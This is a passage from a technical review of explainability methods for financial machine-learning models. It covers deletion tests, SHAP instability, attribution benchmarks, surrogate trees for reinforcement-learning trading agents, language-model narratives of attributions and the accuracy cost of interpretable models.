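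Deletion can also give a false result. Momentum in this model is always +1 or −1, so replacing it with its average gives 0, a value that never occurs. The formula still gives a sensible position at 0, but a neural network trained only on +1 and −1 might output almost anything. The problem is worse with real price data. Suppose a share index traded between 5,880 and 5,920 today, and its average close over the training years was 2,000. Deleting the close gives the model an impossible day, on which the index never fell below 5,880 but closed at 2,000. The forecast may well jump only because the day is impossible, but the experimenter will record the jump as evidence that the close drove the original forecast.

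SHAP has the same trouble, as the two identical signals showed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that software often stores a category as several yes/no columns, and that blanking those columns separately can produce a record that belongs to several categories at once. Retraining the model without the deleted inputs would avoid these impossible records, but the experimenter would then be testing a different model.

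### A finance benchmark with known causes

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the synthetic-data design to asset pricing, credit risk and fraud detection. Each dataset contains two true causes and two or three misleading inputs. In the asset-pricing data, two company fundamentals drive returns, while the misleading inputs are related to returns only because a background factor, such as market sentiment, influences both. In the credit data, the misleading inputs are proxies that correlate with default through social and economic conditions. In the fraud data, they are consequences of fraud, such as a locked account.

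The study trained three types of model on each dataset: a plain neural network, an LSTM (a network designed for sequences) and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. It compared SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler gradient methods with XGBoost's built-in importance, which scores each input by how much it reduced the model's error during training. The tables of attribution scores cover only the XGBoost models. The main score is the share of the two top-ranked inputs that are true causes. The figures in brackets below are the ratio of the average attribution for true causes to the average for misleading inputs.

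| Method | Asset pricing | Credit risk | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in importance | 1.000 (7.42) | 1.000 (5.08) | 1.000 (3.92) |
| SHAP | 0.979 (4.00) | 0.988 (4.35) | 0.984 (3.19) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.410 (1.03) | 0.501 (0.98) | 0.501 (0.98) |

Integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, which would score 0.4 with two causes among five inputs and 0.5 with two among four. A tree model's output stays constant as an input changes, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods have nothing to measure. All three gradient methods got identical scores to three decimal places, which suggests they all failed for this reason. The result therefore has almost no bearing on integrated gradients applied to a neural network. The preprint also concludes that XGBoost gives more causally accurate attributions than the other model types, but it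 publishes no attribution scores for those models.

The three scores of 1.000 for built-in importance reflect only three correct rankings, because this method ranks the inputs once for the whole model. All three rankings came from one random seed. SHAP explains each prediction separately, and its score of 0.979 for asset pricing means that a misleading input reached the top two in at most about 4 per cent of predictions.

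The invented returns were also easy to predict. XGBoost accounted for 95 per cent of their variation, whereas forecasts of real returns usually account for a tiny fraction. A model has far more opportunity to rely on misleading inputs when signals are weaker, so SHAP's scores in this test are probably close to a best case.

A low score on this benchmark can mean that the attribution misreports the model, or that it accurately reports a model that has learned a false cause. In the invented market with earnings and mood, a model that sees volume but not mood will probably use volume as a stand-in. SHAP will then correctly give volume a large credit, which counts as an error on the benchmark. The manager needs a better explanation tool if the attribution is wrong, but she should distrust the model if it has learned a false cause.

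*Causal Pitfalls* distinguishes "model-true" from "world-true" explanations, but its scores combine them. An error in the model and an error in the attribution can therefore cancel out. If earnings are the true cause but the model relies on volume, an attribution that wrongly lists earnings raises the score. An experimenter can separate the two errors by changing only the volume input to the trained model and checking whether the forecast changes. In the fraud data, the true causes stood out least from the misleading inputs. The model probably used the consequences of fraud, since they predict it well, so SHAP's attributions to them may have been correct.

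### Patterns planted in time

Trading models usually take a window of several days or weeks as input, so an explanation has to identify which input mattered and when. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) tested this with synthetic series of 12 variables over 100 time steps. Kim and Park divided the variables into four groups and the time steps into five segments, making 20 blocks, and let one or two blocks determine the outcome. In a third version, they added patterns that were correlated with the real ones but irrelevant to the outcome.

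Kim and Park's own method divides the credit among blocks of this kind. It groups variables that depend on one another, cuts the series where its statistical behaviour changes, and computes a Shapley value for each group in each segment. They scored every method by dividing the number of cells (one variable at one time step) in both the highlighted area and the planted block by the number in at least one of them.

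GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, followed by SequenceSHAP, which assigns credit to stretches of time, at 0.324. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, got 0.080, and TimeSHAP, a version for sequences that scores time steps, got 0.081. If the highlighted area is as large as the planted one, a score of 0.403 means the method found about 57 per cent of the planted cells, and a score of 0.08 means it found about 15 per cent. KernelSHAP probably did poorly largely because it had to score 1,200 cells with the same limited number of model runs as the other methods.

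Kim and Park warn that the comparison may favour their method, because they built the planted patterns from groups and segments, the same units that it uses. When they scored whole blocks instead of cells, its lead over SequenceSHAP shrank, with scores of 0.538 and 0.503. Even with this advantage, the best method missed a large part of the planted pattern. Kim and Park report no accuracy figures for the models trained on the synthetic data, so some of the misses may have occurred because the models had not learned the pattern.

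### Deletion tests on market forecasts

Kim and Park also ran deletion tests on real data, including daily figures for the S&P 500 share index from 2005 to 2024. The model took 20 days of 11 variables as input, among them prices, volume, oil, gold and the VIX (a measure of expected volatility), and forecast the next day's return. The researchers replaced the cells each method ranked highest with averages, a few at a time, and measured how much the forecasting error rose. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 5.94 × 10⁻⁵, against 3.70 × 10⁻⁵ for SequenceSHAP and 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ for KernelSHAP. It also came first on the index when they repeated the test with two other types of network.

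The size of the scores is a reason for caution, however. With one of those networks, a recent design called Mamba, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 6.42 × 10⁻³, more than a hundred times as much. If the error is the squared error that the model minimised in training, its one-day forecasts after deletion were typically wrong by about 8 percentage points. The index moves by about 1 per cent on an ordinary day, so a model that always predicted no change would do far better. Replacing the deleted cells with averages probably gave the network inputs unlike any in its training data, so the test rewarded whichever method chose the most disruptive cells. On electricity data, using zeros or random noise instead of averages lowered GroupSegment-SHAP's score by less than 5 per cent, but this is only mildly reassuring because zeros and noise are no more realistic.

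Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, used deletion on exchange-rate forecasts. They work at the chipmaker NVIDIA and were testing a method of their own. The forecasting model, MOMENT, read 512 past values and predicted the next 72, and each explanation ranked the latest 128 past values by importance. For every future step, the researchers replaced the top-ranked past values with the dataset average. An explanation passed at that step if it met two conditions:

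- The forecast changed by at least a set fraction of its original size.
- The change was at least a set multiple, greater than one, of the change caused by deleting random and low-ranked values.

The pass rate is the share of future steps at which both conditions hold. Because the paper does not give the two thresholds, a pass rate of 80 per cent does not mean that an explanation is 80 per cent correct, and readers cannot compare it with rates from other studies. The table shows the pass rates for exchange rates and the average change in the forecast as the researchers deleted more and more of the top-ranked values.

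| Method | Pass rate | Average forecast change |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 17.3% | 0.056 |
| Attention weights | 13.3% | 0.122 |
| TimeSHAP | 67.6% | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 0.173 |
| NVExplain, basic version | 88.9% | 0.279 |
| NVExplain with surrogate | 59.9% | 0.183 |

Attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each past value, passed less often than a random ranking. Deleting the values with the lowest attention changed the forecast more than deleting those with the highest. A chart of attention weights would have misled anyone who used it to see which past exchange rates most affected this model's forecasts.

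Neither TimeSHAP nor integrated gradients is clearly better. Integrated gradients passed more often, but deleting the inputs TimeSHAP chose changed the forecast more. On weather data, the order of the pass rates reversed, with TimeSHAP passing 64.8 per cent of the time and integrated gradients 48.5 per cent. A trading firm choosing between them would have to run the test on its own model.

The basic version of NVExplain came first on both measures, but its formula raises a doubt about what the test rewards. The method tracks how fast the network's internal state changes as the window moves through time. It scores each past value by a running total of these changes, with weights that depend on their age:

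S(j, h) = Σ m(t − 1 − a) × w(a, h), summed from a = 0 to j − 1

Here j numbers the past values, h is the future step, t marks the forecast, m is the size of a change in the internal state and w is its weight. Neither m nor w can be negative, so the total never falls as j increases. If the software follows the printed formula, it ranks the past values in the same order for every forecast. A fixed ranking can still pass a deletion test if the model relies on the same part of the window every day. It might also fairly describe how the model generally works, but a manager could not use it to explain why today's forecast differs from yesterday's.

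### Different reasons on every run

A simpler check is to run the same explanation twice. SHAP software usually fills in missing inputs from a small sample of past records, known as the background, and a different sample can give the inputs different credits. Hwang and colleagues measured how often this changes the explanation when the model and the case stay the same. None of their datasets involves trading, and the closest ones are about lending.

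How serious the problem looks depends on the metric. A common choice is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of credits. If one run gives two inputs 0.050 and 0.049 and the next run swaps them, the distance is only 0.0014, yet the main reason for the decision has changed. Hwang and colleagues therefore also compared the sets of top three inputs, A and B, with the Jaccard distance:

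D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical, 0.5 if one input differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three differ. Another of their metrics, rank-biased overlap, compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the highest ranks. They also counted how often the first-ranked input changed.

For each case, the researchers ran SHAP five times with 100 background records and compared every pair of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records with ten inputs, they explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 borrowers. The top-ranked input differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs, and 67.7 per cent of the borrowers got more than one "main reason" across the five runs. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset, the top input differed in only 4.4 per cent of pairs. The Euclidean distance barely reflected these differences. With at least 100 background records,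 it exceeded the researchers' benchmark for random variation in at most about 0.2 per cent of comparisons.

The model clearly classified one German Credit applicant as a bad risk, with a probability of 94 per cent, but the explanation varied widely between runs. Six different inputs appeared in the top three over five runs, and none appeared more than three times. He is an extreme example, since the typical applicant in that dataset had three inputs that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

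All of this disagreement comes from the explainer, because the model was fixed. In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues fixed the explainer's random seed and retrained the model. The explainer caused more disagreement than retraining did on the two large datasets, while retraining generally caused more on the two small ones. They caution that this does not prove that dataset size is the reason. They do not give a single figure for the explainer's share of the total instability.

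The calm/turbulent model shows how the background sample causes this. As long as rising and falling prices stay in balance, volatility's credit of 7.5 rises or falls in proportion to the share of turbulent days in the background. A random sample of 100 days will typically contain between 7 and 13 turbulent days, so the credit will typically range from about 5 to 10. A third input with a steady credit of 7 would rank above volatility in some runs and below it in others. If the analyst drew the background from a calm year, volatility would get no credit in any run.

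Explanations vary less with a larger background sample. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs changed in 49 per cent of pairs with 100 background records and in 19 per cent with 1,600. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with typical records found by clustering. The explanations then varied much less between runs, but in many cases they were further from the result SHAP gave with all the training data as background.

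The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. Uddin and Aziz tested this on 590,540 online payments by computing SHAP rankings on 30 resampled datasets and measuring their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. XGBoost, with a version of SHAP designed for trees, scored 0.99, and an LSTM, with a version designed for neural networks, scored 0.50. A third model, which links related payments in a network, scored 1.00, but its explanations were less faithful than XGBoost's.

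## Explanations computed for trained trading models

Nobody knows the true reasons behind the decisions of a trading model trained on real prices, so researchers can't check an explanation against them. They can still test whether different explanation methods give the same reasons, whether those reasons stay much the same when the inputs change slightly, and whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's actions. Only the last test comes close to measuring understanding as defined earlier.

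An early study of a portfolio agent made none of these checks. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2024) applied SHAP, LIME and a general ranking of inputs to an agent that divided its money between cash and shares in Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. The agent trained on prices from 2015 to 2017 and traded from 2017 to 2018. Its 20 inputs were the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of the five shares. The researchers wanted to explain the decisions the agent made while trading, whereas the four earlier studies they found had explained what an agent learned in training.

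They illustrate the result with an imaginary investor who sees that Alibaba's opening price raised the agent's allocation to Apple. She remembers that Alibaba had just reported a strong quarter, which lifted technology shares, and the explanation increases her trust. The SHAP value fits her story, but it would fit many others too. The agent received only prices, not news, and Alibaba's four daily prices move almost together, so the opening price may have received credit that could equally have gone to the closing price.

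### Four agents and one year of trading

*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Malta, applies several checks to the same set of agents. It uses a single random seed and tests the agents on one year of a mostly rising market, so the results are weak evidence about trading agents in general. But the tables are detailed enough to show how useful each check is.

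The four agents trade the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and each uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. A2C and PPO learn from trades made under their current policy, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse stored records of earlier trades. All four trained on daily data from January 2009 to June 2020, and Portelli tested them on data from July 2020 to June 2021.

Each day an agent receives its cash balance, its holdings, share prices and several technical indicators for every share. These include momentum measures and Bollinger bands, which are lines above and below a share's average price that move apart when the price becomes more volatile. The agent then outputs a number between −1 (sell) and 1 (buy) for each share. The agents Portelli explained had learned something, since they earned annualised returns of between 33 and 47 per cent.

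### When methods agree

Portelli computed attributions with SHAP, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which averages integrated gradients over random baselines) and saliency (the size of the gradient at today's inputs). SHAP ranked Bollinger bands among the most influential inputs for all four agents.

Portelli compared the methods by computing Kendall's τ on the inputs that appeared in both methods' top 20. Kendall's τ is the share of input pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

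| Agent | SHAP and integrated gradients | SHAP and GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DDPG | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| TD3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.49 means that the methods ordered about 75 per cent of the pairs the same way, while 0.09 means about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Inputs that only one method ranked in its top 20 don't count towards the score, so two methods with only five inputs in common would score 1 if they ordered those five identically. This may be why integrated gradients and saliency agree so well in the table, although saliency agreed least with the other methods when Portelli compared the full lists of inputs.

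The ten inputs with the highest saliency account for only 8 to 10 per cent of the total. Portelli describes this as a focus on a small subset, since each of the ten is on average 2.5 times as salient as a typical input. But these figures imply that the other 90 per cent or so of the agents' sensitivity is spread over between 250 and 300 inputs.

Three of the four methods rely on the model's gradients, which explains some of the agreement. Even methods that agree completely can leave a reader misinformed. For the calm/turbulent model, SHAP and integrated gradients with an average-day baseline gave identical credits, but neither showed that turbulence makes the model go short.

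### Removing inputs and nudging them

Portelli also ran a form of deletion test on a stand-in rather than the agents themselves. The stand-in was a separate logistic regression trained to predict whether each agent would, on balance, buy, hold or sell. Portelli replaced some of its inputs with zeros and recorded how often its predictions still matched the agent's decisions. If the attributions are right, removing the top-ranked inputs should lower accuracy most and removing the bottom-ranked ones least, with random removal in between. The last three columns average the stand-in's accuracy over different numbers of removed inputs.

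| Agent | Nothing removed | Top-ranked removed | Random removed | Bottom-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| PPO | 0.540 | 0.429 | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| DDPG | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| TD3 | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.513 |

Only PPO clearly shows the expected pattern. A2C's results are in the right order, but they differ by only a few thousandths. For DDPG, removing the inputs ranked most important did less harm than removing random ones, and for TD3 it did less harm than removing those ranked least important. Portelli's conclusion that the test produced the expected pattern is therefore overstated.

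The numbers of days involved are also small. All four accuracies in the first column correspond to whole numbers of days out of 63, which suggests that the test used about a quarter of the year. If so, A2C's three removal scores differ by less than one day, and PPO's advantage over random removal is about five days.

A bigger problem is that the stand-in was wrong on roughly half the days even with all its inputs. It may not use an input that the agent depends on, in which case the test would count a correct attribution as a mistake. Running the agents on the altered inputs would have been more direct, although setting inputs to zero can create impossible market days, as other deletion tests can.

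Portelli measured stability by changing the inputs slightly and comparing the shift in the attributions with the change in the inputs. A score of 1 means, roughly, that a 1 per cent change in the inputs shifts the attributions by 1 per cent, and lower scores are better. SHAP was the least stable method for every agent, with scores between 1.03 and 1.33, while saliency scored between 0.48 and 0.57. Portelli nevertheless ranks SHAP first for its balance of fidelity and stability. The masking table can't support that ranking because it has only one set of scores per agent, apparently from SHAP, and none from other methods for comparison.

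An explanation that listed the same reasons every day would get a perfect stability score of 0, but it could be wrong every time. And if an agent reverses its position when volatility crosses some level, a faithful explanation has to change sharply there too. Stability checks are still useful for catching erratic software, such as SHAP runs that produce a different main reason each time.

### A decision tree in place of the agent

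The thesis comes closest to testing understanding with a set of surrogate trees. Portelli averaged each agent's 30 outputs, rounded the result to sell, hold or buy, and fitted a small decision tree to predict that label. Averaging and rounding discard most of the decision. For example, an agent that buys 15 stocks and sells the other 15 at the same intensity counts as holding.

The table shows how often each tree matched its agent. For comparison, it also shows the score from always guessing the agent's most common action.

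| Agent | Whole year | Most common action | Rising market | Sideways market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 48.6% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| PPO | 56.2% | 35.5% | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| DDPG | 58.2% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TD3 | 57.0% | 45.4% | 60.0% | 55.9% |

All four trees beat the simple guess, but the proportions of buying, holding and selling are identical in the data used to fit them and the data used to score them, so Portelli apparently used the same 251 days for both. Even if an agent had bought, held and sold at random, sorting those days randomly into 14 equal groups, the number of end points in A2C's tree, and labelling each group with its most common action would match about 45 per cent of days. A tree fitted to the same random actions would score higher, because the fitting process selects groups that raise the score. The 48.6 per cent scored by A2C's tree may therefore reflect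 nothing about the agent. The other trees probably capture something, but only a test on new days could establish how much.

The figures by regime are inconsistent with the whole-year figure for A2C. They cover 240 days, and A2C's tree matched at least 51.7 per cent of days in each kind of market, or at least 124 days in total. The whole-year figure of 48.6 per cent is only 122 of 251 days, so the two results cannot come from the same tree and the same labels. Portelli also writes that the trees for DDPG and TD3 fit better in sideways markets, but the table shows this only for DDPG. There is no figure for falling markets, which an investor would most want to know about.

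The trees and the attributions in Portelli's thesis also differ on which indicators drive the agents' decisions, although the thesis treats them as confirming each other. It reports that both point to the same indicators and that Bollinger bands govern many of the branches, but the published importances for each tree add up to 100 per cent without any Bollinger band. In PPO's tree, 60 per cent of the importance belongs to an index of market-wide turbulence, which is missing from all of the thesis's lists of top attributions by regime. Both could be partly right, in which case a manager would need both. A turbulence threshold is the kind of switch that SHAP made look minor in the calm/turbulent model, and the trees describe only the average direction of trading, while the attributions refer to individual shares.

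### How attributions change with the market

Portelli labelled each period as rising, falling or sideways by comparing recent returns with their average and volatility, then listed the top five inputs for each type of market. For PPO, the rising and sideways lists share only one input, a momentum measure for American Express. The falling list shares none with either and consists entirely of upper Bollinger bands. For A2C, the rising and falling lists differ by only one input.

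One year is too short to establish that PPO adapts to the market and A2C does not. PPO's list for sideways markets begins with the same three inputs as its list for August and September 2020, and its list for rising markets begins with the same three as its list for November and December. The differences between regimes may therefore only reflect a few particular weeks. Only 120 of the 30,276 decision records that Portelli later assembled came from falling markets.

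Attributions can also change greatly while the policy stays the same. In the calm/turbulent model, volatility's share of the total credit, ignoring signs, rises from 7.5 per cent on a calm day to 79 per cent on a turbulent one. A client could mistake this for a change of strategy, as with the retrained fund's monthly reports, though here the model hasn't changed either.

Portelli also related the attributions to average returns over 60-day windows to see which indicators made money. Some indicators contributed positively in every window. However, 251 days contain only four non-overlapping 60-day windows, and windows that start a day apart share 59 of their 60 days, so this consistency is weak evidence.

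### LIME and SHAP on return forecasts

A return predictor should be easier to explain than an agent, because it outputs one number and does not have to account for holdings or future rewards. In *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Demirbaga and Xu (2024) applied LIME and SHAP to four models that forecast next month's return on US shares. The data covered 1957 to 2022 and included 209 characteristics of each company.

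LIME and SHAP gave largely similar explanations of each model, but the explanations differed between models. XGBoost and a decision tree relied mostly on past prices and volatility. A neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts from the most similar past cases, relied mostly on company fundamentals. Demirbaga and Xu conclude that past performance is what matters for returns, mainly because XGBoost and the decision tree made better forecasts. The other two models' forecasts were worse than always predicting the average return, so their attributions, even if faithful, explain bad forecasts.

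The study also shows how easily people can read an economic explanation into an attribution. In the XGBoost model, a high return over the past 12 months raised the forecast and a high return over the past six months lowered it. Demirbaga and Xu interpret this as a rebound effect. But the two periods overlap, so the model may be subtracting the six-month return from the 12-month return to measure how the share did more than six months ago. The negative attribution would then be part of that subtraction, as it was when a model subtracted the market's return from a share's, and would not show that recent losers bounce back.

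To improve the models, the study then used an optimisation algorithm that adjusted each model's settings and input weights based on the attributions. On test data, XGBoost's R², the share of variation in returns that the model accounts for, rose from 0.761 to 0.815. The study reports this as an increase of about 2.3 per cent, although 0.815 is 7 per cent higher than 0.761.

It is unclear whether the study measured this gain on untouched data. It used 70 per cent of the data for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing, and according to its introduction, the final evaluation used the test set. That evaluation would be sound if the attributions that guided the changes came only from the training and validation data, but the introduction does not specify their source. Extra tuning can also improve a model by itself, so crediting the explanations would require comparing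 the refined model with one that received the same amount of tuning without them.

The starting R² of 0.761 is more worrying than the gain, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between forecast and actual returns. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also used XGBoost to forecast next month's returns on shares from the same US database, and its average monthly rank correlation was 0.036. The two studies used different measures and inputs, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Most likely, information about the outcomes leaked into the earlier study's inputs or training data. If so, both the explanations and the improvement describe a model that already had some information about the returns it was forecasting.

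### Turning attributions into prose

A language model that turns a trading model's attributions into prose is separate from the trading model, unlike an agent that gives reasons for its own trades. The language model can still add errors to any already in the attributions.

Portelli gave three language models the attributions, regime, action, reward and surrogate rules for 144 trading decisions and asked them to explain each decision to novices or experts. The thesis defines the hallucination rate as the share of indicators mentioned in an explanation that were not on the list supplied for that decision.

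| Language model | Experts, plain prompt | Novices, plain prompt | Range over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.8–14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 1.3–27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.6% | 41.9% | 10.6–43.5% |

Portelli reports in the abstract that more structured prompts, with worked examples, market history or a what-if question, improved adherence to the facts. But in the results, these prompts raised the hallucination rate in 20 of 24 comparisons with the plain prompt. Worked examples made GPT-5's explanations for novices easier to read, raising the readability score from 55 to 65, but they also raised the hallucination rate from 4.4 to 14.1 per cent. The hallucination measure is also lenient, as Portelli acknowledges, because it counts a sentence as correct if it names the right indicator but reverses its effect.

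Kim and colleagues used a stricter check. Their trading model had 30 inputs. For each month, they averaged each input's absolute SHAP values over all shares and expressed the average as a proportion of the total for all inputs. The language model then had to describe how these proportions had changed over six months. Each piece of evidence had an identifier, and the language model had to accompany its text with a list of factual claims that cited those identifiers. A program counted a claim as faithful if it cited permitted evidence and matched that evidence on input, relation and value.

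The main experiment varied how much of the arithmetic the language model had to do. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

| Evidence supplied | Faithful claims | Trends correct | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current attributions only | 91.0% | – | – |
| Six months of raw values | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
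| Calculated changes in rank order | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Similar past periods | 98.9% | 90.0% | 100% |

The narratives were less faithful when the language model received raw history than when it received none. They improved when ordinary code worked out the trends and recorded which inputs had overtaken others, so that the language model only had to report the results. Narratives from smaller Qwen3 models also improved. The trend scores are probably somewhat too low, because the scoring program looked for only one type of claim. In a follow-up, another language model read 400 narratives from the fourth condition without seeing the evidence and correctly identified the direction of change in 399. It scored the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation, so they were accurate but read much like lists.

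This is good evidence that a language model can report SHAP values accurately, but the check doesn't test whether those values describe the trading model correctly. If they understate the role of volatility, a narrative with a perfect score will too. Absolute values also leave out direction. Momentum could switch from raising forecasts to lowering them while its share of the total stayed the same, and the narrative would not mention the change.

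Including similar past periods did not make the narratives more faithful, but readers rated the narratives higher. Kim and colleagues found earlier periods in which the attributions had changed in similar ways and gave the language model the market returns that followed. Predictions of next month's market return based on these periods were hardly better than predictions based on randomly chosen periods, with average errors of 4.00 and 4.04 percentage points. Ten people interested in investing each compared narratives for two cases. Their average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5 when the past periods were included, and their willingness to use such a system rose the most. With only 20 pairs of ratings, the difference could be chance. If it is real, information with almost no predictive value made readers more willing to rely on the system.

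Portelli's user study raises a similar concern. Twelve novices with some background in finance looked at seven charts, each followed by a written explanation. At the end they rated the explanations 4.08 out of 5 for clarity and 3.75 for trust. They were more cautious about individual examples, giving an average of 3.13 when asked whether they would trust the explanation in real trading. Eleven of the 12 wanted both charts and text in a trading assistant. None chose charts alone as the best way to reconstruct an agent's reasoning.

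For the decision tree for TD3, though, eight of the 12 participants found the chart alone easiest to understand. That tree gave the wrong direction for the agent on 43 per cent of the days in the test year. Portelli did not ask the participants to predict what any agent would do next, so the study could not show whether the tree had misled them.

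## Models built to be readable, and what they cost in returns

Most of Portelli's participants found the decision tree easy to understand, but it was often wrong about the agent because it only imitated the agent. If a fund traded on the tree itself, the tree would match every order. Intrinsically interpretable models are appealing because people can read the actual trading rule, so they don't have to ask whether an explanation is faithful. It is less clear whether people can predict what these models will do, or how much return a fund gives up by using one.

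### How the readable designs decide

A sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Here is an invented rule for next month's return, with every quantity in per cent:

forecast = 0.1 + 0.04 × (past year's return) − 0.05 × (volatility)

A short formula might forecast a share's return from its rise over the past year and its volatility. If the share rose 10 per cent and its volatility is 4 per cent, the forecast is 0.3 per cent. A manager can work out that, with the same rise, the forecast would be zero if volatility were 10 per cent. Developers often obtain such formulas with the lasso, a fitting method that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero.

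Sometimes the fitted formula is already well known. In *Idiosyncratic Market Effects in Global Time Series Momentum* (2026), a simple linear regression fitted to all markets together recovers the standard time-series momentum factor, a strategy of betting that rising markets will keep rising and falling ones will keep falling. The training data include a copy of every observation with all signs reversed, so the regression treats rises and falls alike.

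A shallow tree sets a position using a few yes-or-no questions. The calm/turbulent model can be written as a tree with two questions, first whether the market is calm and then whether prices are rising. Each of the four combinations of answers leads to a fixed position, such as −50 units for rising prices in a turbulent market. The switch that SHAP made look minor is now the first thing a reader sees. A tree built on real data would split on a number, such as volatility of 25 per cent, so a tiny change near that number could reverse the position. Each extra level can also double the number of end points, so a tree with ten levels can have 1,024.

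A tree can also serve as an agent's policy, but it then has to take account of what the agent already holds. Suppose that on one branch, for turbulent markets, the agent sells 25 units a day while it holds more than 50 and otherwise does nothing. Starting from 100 units, it sells for two days and stops at 50. The manager can read tomorrow's order directly from the tree, but she has to apply the rule repeatedly to see that the agent never goes short in a crisis. Trees are awkward to train by reinforcement learning because their output changes in jumps. One solution is to train a neural network first, fit a tree to its decisions, and let the tree trade. Any disagreement with the network then affects profits, but the tree is still an accurate description of how the agent trades.

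Additive models give each input its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small trees, while a neural additive model uses a small neural network for each input. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) adapts the neural additive model for insurers and adds a network for each pair of inputs whose effects depend on each other. The reader can look at the curves and ignore the fitted numbers inside the networks.

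The pair terms can be essential. Without one, the additive model that best fits the calm/turbulent rule holds 85 units whenever prices are rising, even in a turbulent market, where the rule itself is short 50. Adding a pair term of 15m units in a calm market and −135m in a turbulent one, where m is momentum as before, reproduces the rule exactly.

Symbolic regression searches for the formula itself. The program starts with random expressions built from the inputs and operations such as addition and division. It alters and recombines the ones that fit best, and penalises long ones. From a record of the smooth version of the same model, it might recover 100m(1 − 1.5u), where u is turbulence. But real returns are noisy, and the program may try millions of expressions on them, so the best fit may be due to chance. Short formulas can also behave in extreme ways. For example, if the position is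 momentum divided by the square of volatility, it quadruples when volatility halves.

### Where readability runs out

Laub and colleagues require an interpretable model to show exactly how each input affects the output and which interactions it uses, and to leave out inputs that matter little. They do not require people to understand every parameter. Leaving out minor inputs is important because an additive model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and 190 possible pairwise interactions, and nobody can keep 210 charts in mind while predicting a trade.

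Readable rules can also have unreadable inputs. "Buy when the news score is above 0.6" is a simple rule, but if a language model produces the score, the manager can't tell which news would push it above 0.6.

The optimiser that turns forecasts into positions causes another kind of trouble. Suppose a transparent model forecasts that share A will beat the market by 0.2 per cent next week and share B by 0.1 per cent. Both have weekly volatility of 4 per cent, and the investor's dislike of risk (γ) is 10, as in the earlier example. If the shares move independently, mean-variance optimisation puts 12.5 per cent of the fund in A and 6.25 per cent in B. With two correlated shares, the formula for B becomes

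w_B = (μ_B − ρμ_A) / (γσ²(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation between the shares and the other symbols are as before. If ρ is 0.9, the optimiser puts 36 per cent of the fund in A and −26 per cent in B. The fund sells B short although its model expects B to do well, because B is a cheap way to offset the risk of holding A. The sign changes when the correlation passes 0.5, a number that appears nowhere in the forecasting model. With 500 shares, the optimiser uses 124,750 correlations.

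### Rudin's case and the forecasters' reply

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable from the start. As Laub and colleagues summarise her case, a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it may misrepresent the model and mislead people. If a simple summary matched the model exactly, the firm could trade on the summary instead. Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models can perform about as well as black boxes when the data is well prepared and the inputs are meaningful. People can also find faults in readable models more easily, and fixing those faults may make the models more accurate.

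Rudin and co-authors later expressed the trade-off as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the developer picks the model that minimises

average error + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

where C sets how much accuracy she is willing to give up. If many models are almost equally accurate, as is likely when signals are weak, a readable one may cost very little.

Laub and colleagues' evidence for this comes from other fields. They cite a study in which readable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes. Their own additive model beat the alternatives in most of their insurance tests. Returns are much harder to predict. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that return forecasts rarely have an R² above 5 per cent.

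When forecasts are this weak, a small gain in accuracy can raise returns a lot. Suppose an asset's average return is zero and a fund sets its position in proportion to a monthly forecast. The yearly Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, is then roughly √(12 × R²). An R² of 0.5 per cent gives about 0.24, and 1 per cent gives about 0.35. If choosing a readable model lowered R² from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the fund would lose almost a third of its return for the same risk.

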